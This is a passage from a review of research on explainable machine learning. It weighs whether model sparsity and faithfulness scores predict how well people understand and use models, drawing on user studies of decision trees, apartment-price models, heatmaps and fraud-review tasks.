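In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested a measure of the work a reader does to follow a model. They counted the operations a computer performs to run the model on one input. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations, and reaching the end takes two more. An input that gets its answer after five questions needs 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations, while another that goes through ten questions in the same tree needs 32. The number of leaves is the same, but the reader has about twice as much to do for the second input.

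In one study, 1,000 people ran three models by hand, following a diagram for a decision tree and filling in a worksheet for a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and a small neural network. They then said what each model would do if one input changed slightly. The 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best got 77% of the original questions right with the tree, 64% with the logistic regression and 60% with the network. On the changed inputs, they got 77%, 62% and 54% right. Guessing would give 50%, and the 54% for the network was too close to that to rule out guessing.

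Participants took longer as the number of operations rose across all the models, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy fell as operations increased, but the detailed results show a clear fall only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues point out that they tested a narrow range of operation counts for logistic regression and the neural network, and that some participants may not have understood the worksheets. The counts for those two models also didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a different kind of model.

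Operation counts are also limited because they measure work for a computer, which does all multiplications with equal ease and processes every feature as just a number. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that cognitive simplicity matters more than computational simplicity. A linear model with convoluted features can be harder to understand than a deep network.

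### Does size affect accuracy?

None of the variations in the alien experiments significantly affected accuracy, but people may still read large decision sets less reliably than small ones. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer over a harder question and still get it right. In earlier pilots with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. The practice questions had also screened out most of the people likely to struggle. A fraud analyst with a queue of payments can't spend another twenty seconds on every hard case, so a larger model might lead to more mistakes.

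Older experiments did find that people were less accurate with larger models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes one by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) that compared decision tables, trees and rules. As the models grew, people answered less accurately, took longer and felt less confident, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. The form of the model also mattered, and people were most accurate with decision tables in a credit-scoring task. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) later found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people could use them.

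In a newer experiment, reported in *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, with the help of a decision tree or a linear model that imitated it. The tree was two or three questions deep, and the linear model used three or six non-zero weights. Participants made 40 predictions, and in another 40 trials they tried to change one feature so that the network would give the opposite answer. The size of the tree or linear model had no significant effect on their success at either task.

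How well the explanation suited the data did affect people's performance. With the explanation on screen, people predicted the mushroom classifier correctly 79% of the time with trees and 66% with weights. For the wines, where the relationships were closer to linear, people did better with weights when they had to work from memory (72%, compared with 64% for trees). A merchant choosing an explanation for its analysts might therefore gain more by picking the right form than by removing three features from an explanation in the wrong form.

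Two features worked better than eight for apartment prices, but three weights worked no better than six for wines and mushrooms. One possible reason is that the tasks required different kinds of answer. A participant who forgets a small weight will get an apartment's price wrong by some amount but may still classify a wine correctly, because a yes-or-no answer depends only on which side of a threshold the total falls. Another is that the wine and mushroom models differed less in size. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so they too studied mainly people who could already read the explanations.

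Sparsity is a fair proxy for how quickly people can use a model, provided that researchers count only the parts a person has to use for one case. It is a weaker proxy for how accurately people can simulate the model. A large difference in size probably matters when people can see the model and must calculate an exact answer. There is no good evidence that removing one leaf from a small tree makes a measurable difference.

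### Following a model that is right

In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared the clear two-feature model with the black-box eight-feature one, the two versions that ought to differ most. On the ordinary apartments, they found no significant difference in how far participants' price estimates deviated from the model's. A difference might be expected if people who can predict a model's output trust it more when it deserves trust. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

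Participants with any of the four versions of the model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people with no model, but less accurately than the model itself, so they would have done better by copying its predictions. Participants who saw the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the opaque eight-feature one.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, tested whether Manhattan prices had confused people. The researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them in line with typical American home prices, and got much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights deviated most from the model and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, but it suggests that sparsity can prevent harm if an organisation has already decided to show people the whole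 model.

Low deviation is an imperfect sign that someone has followed advice, because they may have agreed with the model from the start. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, addressed this with a measure called *weight of advice*,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

The weight of advice is 1 if a person adopts the model's prediction and 0 if they ignore it. If they first estimate $900,000, see a prediction of $1.3 million and settle on $1.1 million, it is 200,000 / 400,000 = 0.5. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew they would see a model's predictions, so the model's presentation couldn't influence their first estimates. The weight of advice again didn't differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature one. It also didn't matter whether the researchers labelled the source of the advice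 "Model" or "Human Expert".

These results don't rule out a benefit in other settings. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it too crude to trust. The eight-feature model lowered its predicted price for additional rooms, to correct for their overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and that may have looked like an error. Either reaction could have made people less willing to follow a good prediction. But real users also know things that a sparse model leaves out, so the first problem is not limited to this experiment. Sparsity has no demonstrated value as a proxy for appropriate reliance on a correct model, beyond the warning about displaying eight weights at once.

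### Catching a model that is wrong

People did worse on the trap apartments when they could see the model's weights. In the first experiment, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't see the weights. For the two-bathroom apartment, which had a real sale price, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who used the model without seeing them, and people with no model made the smallest errors. In the second experiment, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

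This result is the opposite of what many people expect from an interpretable model. Anyone who could see the formula could have noticed that it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights caused *information overload*, so people concentrated on the numbers and failed to notice that the apartment was strange.

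They also suspected *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants set their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still on screen. People who understood the two-feature model had guessed its inflated price fairly well, so the number on their screen was high. People with a black box had assumed the model would account for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, people saw their own initial price instead, and the harm from visible weights did not appear.

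The fourth experiment removed the step of guessing the model's output. It used only the two-feature model, because the number of features had seemed to have little effect on whether people corrected mistakes. Half of the 800 participants saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and that they should take this into account. Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its bad predictions than people who could not, as before. With the warning, both groups moved further from those predictions and no longer differed significantly.

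Since the harm returned without the guessing step, anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results, but two weights are not much to take in. The simple formula may instead have looked so sensible that people didn't question it. The warning would help then too, because it pointed to the problem and asked people to adjust for it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask participants afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had. If people who saw the weights remembered the layout as well as everyone else and still accepted the price, inattention would be an unlikely cause.

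Whatever the cause, people did not catch more errors just because a model used fewer features. A readable model can still help someone who inspects it in advance. The researchers designed their trap apartments by looking at the model's weight on bathrooms and working out where it would produce bad predictions, which would have been much harder with a black box. But if a developer can find a model's flaws this way, it doesn't follow that an analyst reviewing one case after another will notice its errors.

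### What people prefer

In the alien experiments, people's difficulty ratings largely followed their response times. On a five-point scale, each additional line added about 0.05 points and each additional concept about 0.2. Crowdworkers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they had a financial reason to dislike long rules, while a salaried analyst might not have one.

People who know something about the subject may prefer more detail. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment in which Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models of two datasets. The students judged larger models more understandable for employment contracts, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller models more understandable for prescribing contact lenses. Medical experts in a study by Kononenko (1993) rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too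 short. They preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a conclusion from every feature.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested preferences directly with pairs of rules that covered similar numbers of cases but differed in length. For example, the shorter rule might classify a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, and the longer one if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Crowdworkers chose the rule they found more plausible, making 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs.

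People tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no detectable difference for traffic accidents and films. People did not favour shorter rules on any of the four topics.

People may prefer longer rules partly because they misread "and". In ordinary speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so a rule with more conditions might seem to cover more cases. In a follow-up, the researchers added screening questions to check that participants understood "and" in its logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). However, the new questions also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms,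 so the remaining participants may have differed from the original group in more than their understanding of "and".

Another experiment in the series suggests how a preference for long rules could mislead people. When the researchers told participants how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered, people favoured rules with a higher success rate but gave no weight to the number of cases. A long rule can have a high success rate because it closely fits a handful of examples. Someone who ignores the number of cases could easily choose a rule that fails on new data.

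Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied preferences among solutions to packing problems instead of predictive models. In a preregistered study, 73 people compared pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and said which was easier to understand. They preferred solutions with simpler contents in each bin, but their choices were more strongly associated with a tidy layout and similarity to an obvious packing method. Only similarity to the obvious method was reliably associated with how quickly they chose. Similarly, one of two equally long rule lists could be easier to understand if it follows the order in which an analyst normally checks a payment.

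A short explanation can still be wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study image classifiers that first identify concepts in a picture, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use those concepts to name the species. Suppose such a model has 300 concepts available and uses three, none of which is in the picture. Its sparsity is 1 − 3/300 = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Panousis and Marcos propose a measure that combines sparsity with the model's accuracy and the share of active concepts that are present in the picture. In their study with people, this measure tracked trust more closely than any of its parts did, though trust may or may not lead to better decisions.

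Preference and performance also diverged in the apartment experiments. In the first one, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the black-box eight-feature model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), yet followed both equally closely. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of 22 clinicians diagnosing lung disease, found a similar pattern for the format of explanations. Format was associated with the clinicians' speed, mental effort and trust, but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, though a study this small could have missed one. Leaf counts and rule lengths are also poor proxies for preference, because whether people prefer smaller or larger models depends on the subject and the reader.

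### An experiment on size and decisions

The biggest gap in the evidence is how well people do a real job with models of different sizes. The merchant whose analysts review payments for fraud could help fill it by testing decision trees with 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves. As in the apartment experiments, researchers would choose payments on which all the trees give the same answer, so that only the display differs. One group of analysts would see only the answer, and the others would each also see one of the trees. Everyone would work under the usual time pressure.

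Researchers should vary a model's total size and the work per payment separately. With a balanced tree of 16 leaves, an analyst answers four questions about every payment, while a lopsided tree with the same number of leaves can require up to 15. If analysts do equally well with balanced trees of 8 and 16 leaves but worse with the lopsided tree, researchers should penalise path length instead of the number of leaves.

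The researchers would need to record how often analysts overrule correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, as well as time and percent dollar regret. Measuring how often analysts accept wrong answers would require the most payments. Each group would have to review about 385 payments that the model got wrong for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of these mistakes that analysts catch. If the model errs on 10% of payments, each group would have to review nearly 4,000 in total, and more once the researchers allow for similarities between decisions by the same analyst. Adding extra mistakes to the sample would reduce this total, but it might make analysts more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

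Even from this experiment, the merchant couldn't learn how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree, because all the trees would be equally accurate on the chosen payments. Much of the existing evidence has the same limitation. The two apartment models were almost equally accurate, all the models that Slack and colleagues used were perfectly accurate on their test data, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues made every explanation agree with the neural network 90% of the time. Matching the models isolates the effect of size, but the penalty λ sets how many additional errors to accept for a smaller model.

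To measure how much accuracy is lost by using a sparser tree, researchers would have to let analysts use trees that make their natural mistakes. In the earlier example of trees with 4 and 12 leaves, the smaller tree makes 200 more mistakes over 10,000 payments. If all mistakes are equally serious, the smaller tree is worth using for accuracy only if analysts correct at least 200 more mistakes with it than with the larger tree, after subtracting any correct predictions they wrongly overrule.

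## Do faithfulness scores predict what people understand?

Studies comparing popular faithfulness scores with people's performance have found little connection between the two. Many researchers treat a higher score as a sign of a better explanation, which is reasonable, since people should learn more about a model from a more accurate account of it. In an experiment that directly controlled how accurate the explanations were, large errors stopped people from learning how a classifier worked, but many people learned little even from perfectly accurate explanations.

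### How the scores work

Most faithfulness scores come from removing features and recording how the model's output changes. Suppose the merchant's model gives a payment a 0.90 probability of fraud. One explanation ranks four features, from most to least important, as shipping address, card age, device and hour of purchase. Another ranks them in the reverse order. To compute a *deletion* score, a program starts with the top-ranked feature and replaces the features one by one with a neutral value, such as the average over all payments.

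| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hour first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The output falls quickly if the explanation ranks the features that mattered most at the top, so a lower average is better. (Researchers usually plot the outputs as a curve and report the area under it, which is nearly equivalent.) An *insertion* score starts with every feature neutral and restores them in order, so a higher average is better. Restoring the address first gives 0.10, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, an average of 0.65, while restoring the hour first gives an average of 0.40. The two scores must agree in this example, because restoring features in one order passes through the same combinations as removing them in the reverse order. They may disagree for other pairs of rankings.

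Some explanations pick out a set of features without ranking them. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's confidence falls without those features, and *sufficiency* is how much it falls with only those features. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), a model rates a short film review as positive with confidence 0.7. If its confidence is 0.4 without the words the explanation picked out, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

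All these scores depend on the model's response to damaged inputs. A review with a tenth of its words missing looks unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. In *remove-and-retrain*, researchers delete the top-ranked features from all the training and test cases, train a new model and see how much accuracy it loses. The new model has at least been trained on inputs of this kind, but Hsia and colleagues object that it is no longer the model that the explanation was about. If card age and account age carry the same information, a model retrained without one can switch to the other without losing accuracy, and an explanation that correctly named the first will look wrong.

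Other scores compare the explanation with a region that researchers believe is the right answer. In the *pointing game*, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box someone has drawn around the object. *Intersection over union* divides the area the heatmap and the box share by the total area they cover. If the heatmap highlights 200 pixels, the box contains 300 and they share 100, the score is 100 / 400 = 0.25. Researchers make a similar comparison with text when they check attribution scores against people's labels for individual words, a practice that *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) counts among the field's errors of reasoning. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises much the same objection to boxes as Jacovi and Goldberg raised to explanations people had marked. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a heatmap that correctly highlights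 the water will score badly.

Researchers can avoid this by constructing data with a known answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model learned to label these reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles, because nothing else in the text predicted the label. But the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, barely more than chance, since they made up 7.9% of the words.

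The last common test is a *randomisation check*. Researchers replace the model's learned parameters with random ones and produce the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a sanity check that is most useful for deep networks. A method can pass and still describe the model wrongly, because the check only tests whether the explanation changes when the model does.

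### Scores that disagree

These procedures all aim at faithfulness, but they can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show why by writing eight criteria in a single form,

F(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, and designing a criterion involves three choices. The *comparison* rule ν determines which altered inputs ω are compared with the original. The *assessment* ℓ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* A combines the assessments into one number. A typical deletion score compares the original with inputs missing the top one, two, three or more features, assesses each by the fall in the model's output, and averages the results. For sufficiency, the only altered input contains only the chosen features,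 and a small fall in output counts in the explanation's favour. Remove-and-retrain doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different explanation scores best on each of three criteria: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity*. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity in this example is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in score when that feature is removed.

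| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 perfectly match the effects of removing each feature alone. But features 3 and 4 can largely substitute for each other. Removing either one lowers the score only slightly, but removing both lowers it by 19, so the explanation that names them scores higher on comprehensiveness.

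Each of the three criteria measures something correctly. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation that names two features is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they would be enough to produce it, and these claims aren't always both true. On this view, there is no one correct faithfulness score, and researchers should decide which claim they want an explanation to convey and choose the criterion that tests it.

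In practice, faithfulness metrics disagree only partly. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 explanation methods on four models that read documents such as receipts and forms, using eight datasets and 17 metrics. Five faithfulness metrics, including a deletion score and sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Another, sensitivity-n, correlated with those five at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity (in a version that adds random noise to the input) and monotonicity showed no correlation with the rest. Monotonicity was 0 in most cases because the slightest irregularity in a curve counts as a failure, and infidelity was nearly identical for most methods, so neither was useful for ranking them.

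The five metrics may agree partly because they share a procedure. All five mask features, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same neutral values for the metrics as for the explanation methods. Occlusion, which scored as the most faithful method, also works by masking parts of the input with those values. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that this kind of overlap gives a method an advantage. Occlusion may still be the most faithful of the 13 methods, but these scores can't show how much of its lead comes from its similarity to the metrics.

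### Raising a score without changing the explanation

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues tested how far this applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because a text with words missing is easy to recognise, they could train a detector to tell whether an input was an original review, only the highlighted words, or the review without those words. Originals went to the ordinary model, which produced its usual prediction and explanation. When the detector recognised a review without its highlighted words, the program reported zero confidence in the original label, which maximises comprehensiveness.

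With attention weights as the explanation, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The model's accuracy stayed the same, as did its predictions and explanations on the original reviews, so a reader would have seen no difference. Even explanations that highlighted random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the ordinary methods, had scored without the trick.

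Another benchmark, EVAL-X, was meant to be harder to cheat. It uses a separate model, trained on reviews with random words missing, to catch explanations that just encode the answer, such as highlighting only a full stop in every positive review and only a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found that simple encoding schemes could still get the best possible scores.

These are deliberate exploits, and the paper doesn't show that developers use anything like them. A developer who tries a hundred versions of a method and keeps the top scorer might move toward similar exploits by accident, but nobody has measured how often that happens. The experiment does show that a score can rise a lot with no improvement in what people see. One proposed remedy is to train the model on masked texts as well, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hsia and colleagues reply that even if this flaw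 were fixed, researchers would still lack a positive argument that the scores are useful.

### Comparing scores with people's results

*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes several new measures for heatmaps and recommends testing all such measures against a user experiment. A few researchers have done this for existing scores.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an image classifier's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods, Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. The researchers then compared people's accuracy on each picture with how well the heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object.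 The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and Extremal Perturbation on both sets of pictures.

This is weaker evidence against faithfulness scores than it appears. Overlap with a box measures whether the heatmap covers the object, not whether it reflects what the classifier used. As few as two people saw a given picture with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for each picture is a very rough estimate, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. People also often judged the label correctly when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves.

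Colin and colleagues tested a deletion score with a task that required people to learn about the model. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures and a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on new pictures with no explanation on screen. In one scenario, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time in the final test, compared with 63% for those who trained without explanations. Three of the six attribution methods helped significantly in this scenario, and three helped with a classifier of leaves. None helped with a classifier that often confused two species of fox.

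The deletion score didn't predict which methods would help. Its relationship with usefulness was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best. Colin and colleagues looked for other explanations and found that simpler heatmaps (those whose image files compressed to a smaller size) were more useful in the husky scenario. Across all the scenarios, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. For example, learning that the classifier relies on a fox's ears doesn't help someone who can't tell what about the ears matters.

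Each scenario had only six methods, so the correlations are based on very few points. With six independent points, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.8 and 0.8. The results suggest that the deletion score isn't a dependable guide, but they can't rule out a moderate relationship.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kares and colleagues (2025) that compared three heatmap methods by people's opinions, their performance on simplified tasks, and computed metrics. The three kinds of evaluation did not agree on the best method. With only three methods, though, any two evaluations would pick the same winner a third of the time by chance.

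*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The researchers compared these ratings with seven metrics, such as the number of features changed and the distance from the original case. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or more. The researchers considered this acceptable because a metric that stands in for people's judgements ought to correlate strongly with them. But they asked people whether the explanations were understandable, plausible and satisfying, not whether they could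 predict the model. Most of the metrics also measured something other than faithfulness. The study therefore casts doubt on these metrics as proxies for people's opinions of explanations, but does not show whether the metrics predict understanding.

### Why comparing methods can mislead

Even a large study of this kind would have trouble isolating the effect of faithfulness, because explanation methods also differ in other ways, such as whether they highlight one compact patch or scattered dots. Nguyen and colleagues dropped three well-known methods after a pilot because the heatmaps were too noisy for people to use.

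Comparing only faithfulness scores and people's accuracy can make faithfulness look harmful even when it helps, if the more faithful methods have more cluttered displays. Suppose every 10 points of faithfulness raise people's accuracy by 3 percentage points, and a cluttered display lowers it by 10. Method A is 90% faithful but cluttered, and method B is 70% faithful and clean. People using A gain 6 points over B from its faithfulness but lose 10 from the clutter, so they score 4 points lower. Baer and colleagues suggest that differences in complexity could explain the negative relationship in some of Colin and colleagues' data. They add that the methods in such studies often have similar faithfulness scores, which makes any effect of faithfulness harder to detect.

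Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only an explanation's correctness. Baer and colleagues cite three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with clearly incorrect ones, in which people identified birds, classified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse. But real explanation methods differ in correctness by degrees. The experiments also measured how well people did the tasks with the AI's help, and people may have done worse because they trusted the AI less rather than because they understood it less.

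### Setting correctness in advance

Baer and colleagues tested four degrees of correctness in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. Each participant saw a jagged line on a chart and predicted whether an AI would label it class A or class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points, to which the researchers added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide at a random position. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily tell which one mattered without help.

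A heatmap along the line showed which part the AI had supposedly used. There was no real AI. The researchers fixed each label when they generated the line, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was. They made the heatmap less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. The colours, smoothness and noise were the same at every level. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

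About 50 people worked at each level. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, then another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
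| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% than at 100%, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a slight gain. From 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

They interpret this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors hardly matter. A simpler reading is that people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their performance could not fall much further. A steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same averages. Testing 75%, 80%, 90% and 95% would help to distinguish the two readings and would also cover the range where a developer might hope to improve a good method.

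The averages don't show the split between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps seem to have mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than slightly lowering everyone's accuracy. Based on the published averages and spreads, heatmap correctness accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in accuracy between participants, and the rest came from differences between people and from luck.

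Some people also predicted the AI's output well without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the pattern but struggled to put it into words, since a brief answer about an abstract line is hard to write and to grade. Others may have found a way to use the heatmap without learning what the AI did, which is a general limitation of forward simulation. People's sense of their own understanding was also unreliable. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they were barely better than chance.

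This experiment is the best evidence so far that faithfulness affects understanding, but it used one artificial task with a simple rule. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or misled people. The experiment also didn't directly test deletion or sufficiency scores. The researchers controlled how correct the heatmaps were, whereas a developer has to estimate correctness using one of the scores that give conflicting results. Nobody knows where LIME or Grad-CAM would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%.

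### Is faithfulness only a minimum requirement?

Supporters of faithfulness scores can reply that the scores were never meant to predict understanding, which also depends on the display, the difficulty of the rule and what people already know. An explanation has to be faithful before anyone can learn about the model from it. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold roughly this view, and Shanklin and colleagues say most uses of explanations require faithfulness. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis is based on relevant evidence needs an accurate account of the model, and so does a developer looking for the cause of an error.

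Baer and colleagues' results fit this reply well. Almost nobody learned the rule from badly wrong heatmaps, and some people didn't learn it even from correct ones. The reply could also explain the weak correlations, because if all the methods in a study are faithful enough, differences in people's results must come from something else.

Colin and colleagues found that the methods people found more useful tended, if anything, to have worse deletion scores. The heatmaps from which people learned a classifier's rule must have been faithful enough to teach it, even though their deletion scores were worse. A good deletion score is therefore not necessary for understanding a model, though faithfulness may well be.

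Whether faithfulness is necessary also depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues included heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and ignores the classifier. On ordinary photographs of everyday objects, people with these heatmaps checked the classifier's answers more accurately than people who saw only its confidence, as did people with real attributions. The heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object. Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict the classifier's answers, and a similar control that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture gave no real benefit in any of the three scenarios. An explanation that ignores the model can help people check its answers but is unlikely to help them learn how it works.

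If faithfulness is a minimum requirement, its scores can be used to filter out methods that fall short. But the common practice of ranking methods by score and presenting a small rise as progress is justified only if people benefit from differences of that size. Baer and colleagues' comparison between 85% and 100% was too imprecise to establish whether they do.

Sometimes faithfulness matters whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. American lenders that turn down an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe what the lender considered. The lender still has to decide what the notice should claim. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that divides responsibility for a refusal among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's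 risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries.

That is a defensible account of how the score arose. But if the record of heavy credit use is a mistake, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. The notice gives the applicant no cause to check that record. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but fail on others. If a penalty applies when either of two characteristics is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed as a reason.

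## Do simplified tasks and simulated users give the real task's answer?

Many of the experiments on sparsity and faithfulness tested whether people could predict a model's output. A fraud analyst never has to do that, because the model's score is already on the screen. Researchers use this simplified task because testing experts at work is expensive, and some now also replace the people with a trained algorithm or a language model. These substitutes are worth using only if we can learn something about the real task from their results.

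### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

Buçinca and colleagues tested the same explanations on a simplified task and on the decision they were meant to support. Participants worked with a simulated AI that judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The researchers made the AI wrong on six of the 24 photographs.

There were two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and people had to work out what the plates had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could reason from general rules about those foods. Either kind could expose a mistake. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the four examples showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. For a plate with apples and beets, the list included avocado and bacon.

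In the simplified task, participants learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, they saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the fat content. Everyone who saw explanations had examples for half the questions and ingredient lists for the other half. All participants were crowdworkers. The researchers analysed data from 183 people on the simplified task and 102 on the real one. In the real task, 65 people saw explanations, 19 saw only recommendations and 18 had no AI.

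| | Predicting the AI | Deciding about the food |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
| Share who preferred the AI with examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 (examples, lists) | 3.55, 3.40 | 3.44, 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong (examples, lists) | 40%, 41% | 63%, 48% |

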